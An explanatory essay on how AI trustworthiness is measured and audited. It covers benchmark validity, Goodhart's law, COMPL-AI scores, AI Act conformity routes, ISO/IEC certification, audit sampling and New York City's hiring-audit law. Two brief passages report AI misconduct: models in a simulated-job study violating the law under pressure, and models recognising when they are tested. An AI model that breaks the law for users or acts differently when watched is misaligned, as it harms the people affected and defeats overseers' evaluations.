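Suppose the bank has been lending to a small random sample of people the model would refuse. The sample includes 60 newcomers with no local credit history, and seven of them default. That is about 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 22%. The model had estimated 30%, so the critic is right about newcomers. The bank can narrow its main claim to applicants with a local credit history and have loan officers decide the other cases. The verdict then includes this limit, which could not be expressed by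 "0.70" or "pass" alone.

The reliability of an assurance case depends on how well people challenge it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the danger. The software company has the same reason to look for evidence that supports its claims, so someone outside it should write the rebuttals. Assurance cases also take time to read and are hard to rank against each other.

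For a high-risk system, an assurance case with a few fixed minimums seems the best of these options. An average is good enough for comparing two versions of the same model, as long as the separate scores stay visible.

### Whether the numbers measure what they are named after

All three methods assume that a robustness score measures robustness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as how well a benchmark score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity. About 78% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

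BBQ, a common test of social bias, illustrates the problem. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. A supplier whose BBQ accuracy improves may therefore have a model that reasons better and is just as prejudiced. (BBQ also has a separate bias score, which this comparison did not use.)

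Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently, and a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. A buyer therefore can't substitute one "bias score" for another. Desai and colleagues caution that these differences don't prove the tests are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently.

A valid measure can also stop being valid once people aim at it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces this idea, known as Goodhart's law, to the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that patterns in monetary statistics often broke down when policymakers tried to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

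Developers of language models came to treat MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time. This suggests it may have seen the test during training, in which case its score partly measured memory.

This can happen without anyone cheating. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) lists selection among the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, along with causal intervention and adversarial behaviour. Suppose the software company trains 20 versions of the loan model, and each has a true loss of five points of accuracy when the bureau field is empty. In a test of 2,000 loans, the standard error is about 0.62 points. If the errors are independent, the version that scores best will typically show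 a loss of 3.8 points. A company with a four-point limit would release that version in good faith, although it is no more robust than the other 19.

### Benchmarks built from the law

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) tried to turn the AI Act into a set of benchmarks for language models. They started from the ethical principles in the Act's recitals, derived technical requirements from them, and assigned existing benchmarks to those requirements. One robustness test, for example, measures how far spelling errors, dialect and paraphrases change a model's MMLU score. They tested 12 models on up to 23 benchmarks, converted every result to a scale from 0 to 1, and took simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements.

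Three models tied at 0.74 overall:

| Model | Overall | Technical robustness and safety | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B Chat | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Qwen1.5-72B Chat | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Mixtral-8x7B Instruct | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

A customer who needs robustness would have good reason to prefer Qwen, but the overall score does not show this. Weak tests can also raise the averages. Every model scored a perfect 1 for protecting user privacy because the benchmarks could not detect memorised personal data in any of them. Without the whole privacy category, which also covers copyright, the overall scores of the three tied models would fall to about 0.67 or 0.68.

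The benchmark by Guldimann and colleagues has no score for accountability. They note that the recital mentions accountability without defining it, and they test models separately from the organisations that use them. A bank that couldn't explain 80% of its refusals would therefore lose no points on this benchmark.

The COMPL-AI paper warns that its results have no legal force. INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute that helped create COMPL-AI, was less careful in later publicity. It announced "Serious Compliance Gaps" after applying the framework with LatticeFlow to smaller models derived from DeepSeek's. A low score may point to a real problem, but it can't establish a breach of the EU AI Act.

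The developers have since rebuilt the suite. They are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy or have leaked into training data, according to ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*. They also changed how some tests work, so old and new scores are not directly comparable, even on a benchmark that has kept its name. A supplier that reports a rise from 0.74 to 0.80 between the two versions has therefore not shown an improvement.

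Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026) put 12 models into ten simulated jobs, each of which tempted the model to violate a provision of the AI Act or EU data protection law. Over more than 3,000 runs, the models' average compliance ranged from 7% to 54%, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest. Every model failed every run of two scenarios. In one, a customer service agent with orders to sell upgrades deals with a worried elderly woman, and the other involves inferring employees' emotions. If all ten scenarios count equally, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged about 68% on the other eight.

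These figures come from a deliberately hard test. The simulated user applied pressure and could read the model's internal reasoning, and the models were not told to obey the law. Aithos accepts that the results compare models' resistance to illegal uses and don't predict how often they would break the law in real jobs. It also doesn't specify what level of compliance would be acceptable, despite the title.

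### Whether a system can be trustworthy at all

Some philosophers think that all these scores measure the wrong kind of thing. In 1986, Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by the fact that trust can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Katherine Hawley's account, which Ferrario discusses, explains this difference by commitment, since we trust a person when we think she has committed herself to something and we count on her to follow through. On this view, the bank and the software company can deserve trust because they have made commitments, but the loan model has made none and can only be reliable. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense in 2019, arguing that only people can be trustworthy.

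The objection matters in practice because if a bank tells a refused applicant that its system is trustworthy, she may look for faults in the software when she should be asking who approved it.

Defenders of the standards can reply that "trustworthiness" is a technical term. The ISO/IEC definition requires only verifiable performance, not intentions or promises. Ferrario similarly adapts Hawley's account so that a system deserves trust if it meets documented commitments about accuracy, fairness and other properties. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* adds that people who use a certified system do more than rely on it, because the provider's assurance and human oversight support the certificate.

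This reply works for robustness and drift, which a tester can measure without deciding what trust is. It works less well for accountability, because only people and organisations can answer for a decision. It also doesn't determine how the public understands "trustworthy". Few applicants will know the ISO/IEC definition, and many will take the word as a promise that somebody is looking after their interests.

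Legal scholars complain instead that "trustworthy" in EU law has come to mean "acceptably risky". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* traces this change from the Commission's 2020 white paper, which treated trustworthiness as necessary for the uptake of AI, to the 2021 proposal for the Act. The proposal banned uses with unacceptable risks and relied on conformity assessments to make high-risk systems trustworthy. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) likewise concludes that trustworthiness in EU governance is "fundamentally about risk management".

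A law can sensibly require risk management, which is easier to enforce than a duty to deserve trust. But a risk that is acceptable to a bank can be unacceptable to the people it wrongly refuses. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that judging which risks are acceptable is not merely a technical matter, and that these judgements will promote trustworthiness only if the people who make them have legitimacy.

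These works discuss the proposed Act, but the final version kept the idea. Article 9 requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall risk to be acceptable. A provider therefore can't use a model's good robustness results to excuse an unacceptable risk of discrimination, as averaging could allow. But the provider still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable, and the Act gives applicants no say in that judgement.

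## What audits and certificates can show

The bank and its applicants must rely on the software company's own judgement of its loan model unless someone else checks the model. An audit checks an organisation or a system against stated criteria, and a certificate is a formal statement that it met them. The certificate may cover a supplier's management, its product, or only one department.

### Certifying a company and certifying a product

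A company that wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, hires a certification body, usually a private firm. ISO/IEC (2025) set out the rules for these bodies in ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. DIN (2026) has published a draft of a European edition. Accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. India's accreditation board, NABCB, does this with a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), which reproduces most of the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1.

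A certificate under these rules covers how the company runs its AI work. It must state that it does not authorise the company to label products. The company also may not use the certification mark in a way that suggests the loan model is certified. A note in the general standard adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

A product certificate covers the model. To issue one, an assessor would need a scheme, a set of rules for one kind of product. The scheme might limit the loss of accuracy to six percentage points when the credit bureau field is empty. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a product scheme reuse a management system certificate to avoid duplicate tests. The assessor could then accept that the company controls its software versions properly and spend her time testing the model.

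| Assessment | Who carries it out | What the bank learns from a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A certification body | The company manages its AI work as the standard requires |
| Product certification | A product certification body | The model met the scheme's requirements |
| AI Act, internal control | The provider | The provider declares that its system meets the law |
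| AI Act, notified body | An outside body that a member state has designated | An outsider examined the system's documentation and the provider's quality system |

### Two routes under the AI Act

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who assesses a high-risk system before release. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including credit scoring, recruitment, exam marking, critical infrastructure, migration and the courts, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking, so a loan model can carry the marking without an outside check.

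The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies faces or infers emotions, may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or migration authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. A notified body can demand access to training and test data, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory, and as a last resort ask for access to the model. Its certificate for a biometric system lasts at most four years.

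AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, which usually involves an outside body.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the quality management standard was still the only harmonised one in October 2026. If that is still true when the duties begin, every biometric provider will need an outside assessor, while the loan company will not. There may also be too few assessors. The European Commission listed delays in designating them among the problems that led it to propose the 2026 amendment.

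According to its recitals, the Act starts with the internal route because existing certifiers have experience with product safety rather than with the risks of AI. That caution is reasonable, since an inexperienced assessor might approve a bad system and make it look safer than it is. The Commission can later move other uses to the outside route, but for now no outsider has to examine a system before a company uses it on someone applying for a loan or a job.

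### An audit from scope to correction

Suppose the software company applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose **scope** is "the design, sale and support of credit-scoring software". The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the company's risk assessment covers connections to outside services, including the developer that hosts the statement reader. The bank should still read the scope on the certificate, because a certificate for the company's recruitment software would not be evidence about its credit-scoring software.

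The audit criteria are the standard's requirements and the company's own procedures. If a procedure allows accuracy to fall by four points, the auditor checks that the company followed that procedure. She must also check that the company identified the controls its risk assessment calls for, but she has no outside figure to compare the four points with.

The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors study the design of the management system on paper and write a report. In the second, they use interviews, observation and records to check whether staff do what the documents describe. Suppose the company released 20 model versions last year, and its procedure requires the head of risk to approve each one. The auditors sample eight releases and find two without an approval.

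The auditor records a **finding** of nonconformity, which must name the unmet requirement and describe the evidence. She may not downgrade it to an "opportunity for improvement". She also may not suggest a cause or solution, because she would then be judging her own advice at the next audit.

The company has to do that work. It finds that a deputy approved both releases by phone while the head of risk was on leave. The **correction** is to review those two releases properly. The corrective action, which deals with the cause, is to change the release software so that it blocks any version without a recorded approval.

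If auditors find a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify that the company has fixed it before granting the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months, it must repeat the second stage of the audit. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the company's plan to fix it. A company can therefore receive a certificate while its auditors know of minor faults it has not yet fixed.

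People who did not take part in the audit make the final decision. The certification body returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and carries out a full audit every three years. The company normally knows the dates in advance and may object to particular auditors, but the body can visit at short notice to investigate a complaint.

The body gives its report to the company and keeps most of what it learns confidential. The bank can check whether the certificate is valid and what it covers, but it has to ask the company for the findings. The bank should ask before signing a contract, while the company still has a reason to agree.

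An applicant who is refused a loan can complain to the company's certification body, which must examine whether the company's management system is working and refer a valid complaint to the company. But the body's strongest penalty is to withdraw the certificate, which would not get the applicant a loan.

### The arithmetic of sampling

Auditors cannot read everything, and the rules require them to tell the client that their evidence is uncertain because it comes from a sample. The rules call for "appropriate sampling" but do not specify how many records to check, although that number largely determines what the audit can establish.

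Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the bank's records fail to explain a refusal. If a share p of the records is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all sound is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%, so 59 sound records in a row let the auditor state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 5%. The 3/n rule for robustness tests is an approximation of the same calculation. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives the sample she needs for any other limit:

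n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The bank refuses 2,000 people a month, or 24,000 a year. If checking a record takes 20 minutes, the cost rises quickly as the limit falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Sound records needed | Faulty records a year at that rate | Time to check the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,200 | 20 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 240 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 24 | 1,000 hours |

A bank with a clean sample of 59 could therefore have more than a thousand unexplained refusals a year. A sample of that size is still useful, because it would almost certainly expose a bank that could explain only 20 refusals in 100.

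If one of the 59 records is faulty, the auditor can only conclude that the failure rate is below about 8%. To allow for one fault and still support the 5% limit, she would need to sample 93 records, and she should choose that number before she starts.

The calculation assumes that she chooses the records at random from the whole year. It does not apply if the bank selects them, because the bank can choose its best files. If she samples only last month's records, the result applies only to that month.

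Random samples can also miss problems that affect few people. In an earlier example, the model wrongly refused 50 reliable applicants a month, mostly newcomers from abroad. They make up 2.5% of refusals, so a random sample of 59 refusals has about a 22% chance of containing none of them. It will typically contain one or two, which would hardly reveal a pattern. A separate sample of 59 newcomers would be a better use of the auditor's time.

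An auditor also has to decide what counts as a fault. If she checks only whether each file is complete, a wrong decision will pass as long as it is fully documented.

### Drafts for assessing the system itself

Standards bodies are working on rules for assessing AI systems directly, but in 2026 the main ones were unfinished:

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18285 | A European framework for assessing the conformity of AI | In development, July 2026 |
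| ISO/IEC 42007 | Guidance for people who write assessment schemes for AI systems | Committee draft approved with comments by February 2026; in development, July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC NP 26582 | Assessing whether an AI system gives correct results | Proposal, with a vote on starting work open until 29 April 2026 |

The dates come from ETUC and ILNAS. ETUC's newsletter misprints 42007 as 42107. ILNAS's July list of major projects omits the third document, but the list is only a selection. A European technical report on AI conformity assessment appeared in 2024, but technical reports set no requirements for companies to meet.

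The proposal on "functional correctness", or whether a system gives correct results, comes closest to what the bank wants to know. It would set requirements for assessing this, based on the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, which is being revised. An assessor might then certify, for example, that the loan model gets at least 88% of cases right on a test set representing the bank's customers. ISO/IEC 42007 would instead guide the people who design schemes.

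### New York City's audit law

New York City has had an audit law longer than any other jurisdiction, so there is some evidence of what such a law achieves. Its Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

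The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

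These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's, so two employers can use the same software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have put the audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

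Employers also have a reason not to publish an audit. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation, but a published audit with bad figures could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs more. Published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month search that found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The search found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8.

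Most audits lacked data on some applicants' race or sex, which makes even the good ratios uncertain. In the example above, another 50 applicants might not have stated their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it selected 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio rises to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these limits for every audit that gave the number of applicants with missing data, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this extreme case is unlikely, and when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

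In 16% of the reports, the audit used artificial test data instead of real hiring data. The law allows this where real data are insufficient. One auditor filled in candidates' scores with a random number generator. Because random scores are on average the same for every group, a tool would look fair in such a test however it treats real candidates.

### What the state found when it checked the city

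In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both teams had the same documents, so the results differed because of how they read them. The city department did not use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

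The city relied mainly on complaints and received few. When the state's auditors called the city's information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer she was accusing. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

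Critics had blamed part of this on the law's text. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state's review concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. If the state is right, the department could have done more without a new law.

The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints, closer review of bias audits, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that didn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their firm sells these audits and would benefit from it.

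### Who pays the auditor and what the auditor sees

New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays for the audit. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection reported whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published case in which the auditor had failed a tool. Its clients may have had good tools, or clients with bad results may not have published them, and an outsider cannot tell which.

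The ISO/IEC rules are stricter. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not carry out their internal audits. The certification body still depends on its clients' fees, and a client that dislikes its auditors can switch to another certification body.

Limited access is often a bigger obstacle. Most New York employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't see the vendor's training data or inspect how the software works. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a company can declare source code or raw data too sensitive to show. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit properly without them, and refuse to start if it can't.

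*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit requires more than sending a model questions and reading its answers. It calls for auditors to also see the model's internal workings, along with documents such as the developer's training methods and earlier test results. An auditor who could only question the loan model could measure how often the statement reader misses a carer's allowance, but could not find out whether the developer already knew about the errors. Developers have fair reasons to worry about leaks, though auditors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises.

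Public information does not fill the gap. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published in December 2025, scores developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 for what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition used revised criteria and a different set of companies, so the fall does not prove that each company became more secretive. The index measures disclosure, not conduct, so a developer could score highly by being open about poor practice.

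### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Two developers went further in 2026 and placed outside evaluators inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

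OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If their agreements allow it, these evaluators can see things that no outside tester could, such as internal discussions and unreleased models. They can also choose to look at something the company did not think to show. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Both have inside access, but bank examiners work for the state and banks must by law answer them, whereas METR relies on an agreement with the company it examines. Readers also can't judge the importance of redacted passages, though an evaluator could help by stating whether any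 redaction affected the conclusions.

Inside access may become more important as models get better at recognising tests, because good behaviour in a test is then weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes increased signs of test awareness.

### Whether weak audits do more harm than good

Critics of auditing worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a superficial audit to make a bad practice look respectable. In New York, for example, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit there used only test data and coloured every result green. A candidate who reads such an audit may trust the tool more than if there had been no audit, and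 a manager may stop looking for problems. An employer accused of discrimination might also cite the audit as proof that it took care.

Defenders can point out that even poor audits leave documents behind. The state's auditors could find 17 potential violations, and Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the ratios, only because employers had published something to examine. A company that has written down its tolerance of four points, and the name of the person who approved it, can't later claim that nobody made that choice. Under the AI Act, a provider that signs the declaration takes responsibility for the system's compliance. If it gives an authority false or misleading information in reply to a request, it can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover, normally whichever is higher.

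The defenders' case is stronger when an authority reads the documents carefully, which New York's mostly did not do for two years. It also depends on what the documents contain. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data only where the auditor had reported the number of missing applicants. They could seldom tell whether a tool had changed between annual audits, because the reports lacked version numbers and some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. They recommend that employers submit every audit to a public archive in a standard format, with the tool's version and the dates of the data. This would add a few lines to a report the software company already has to write.
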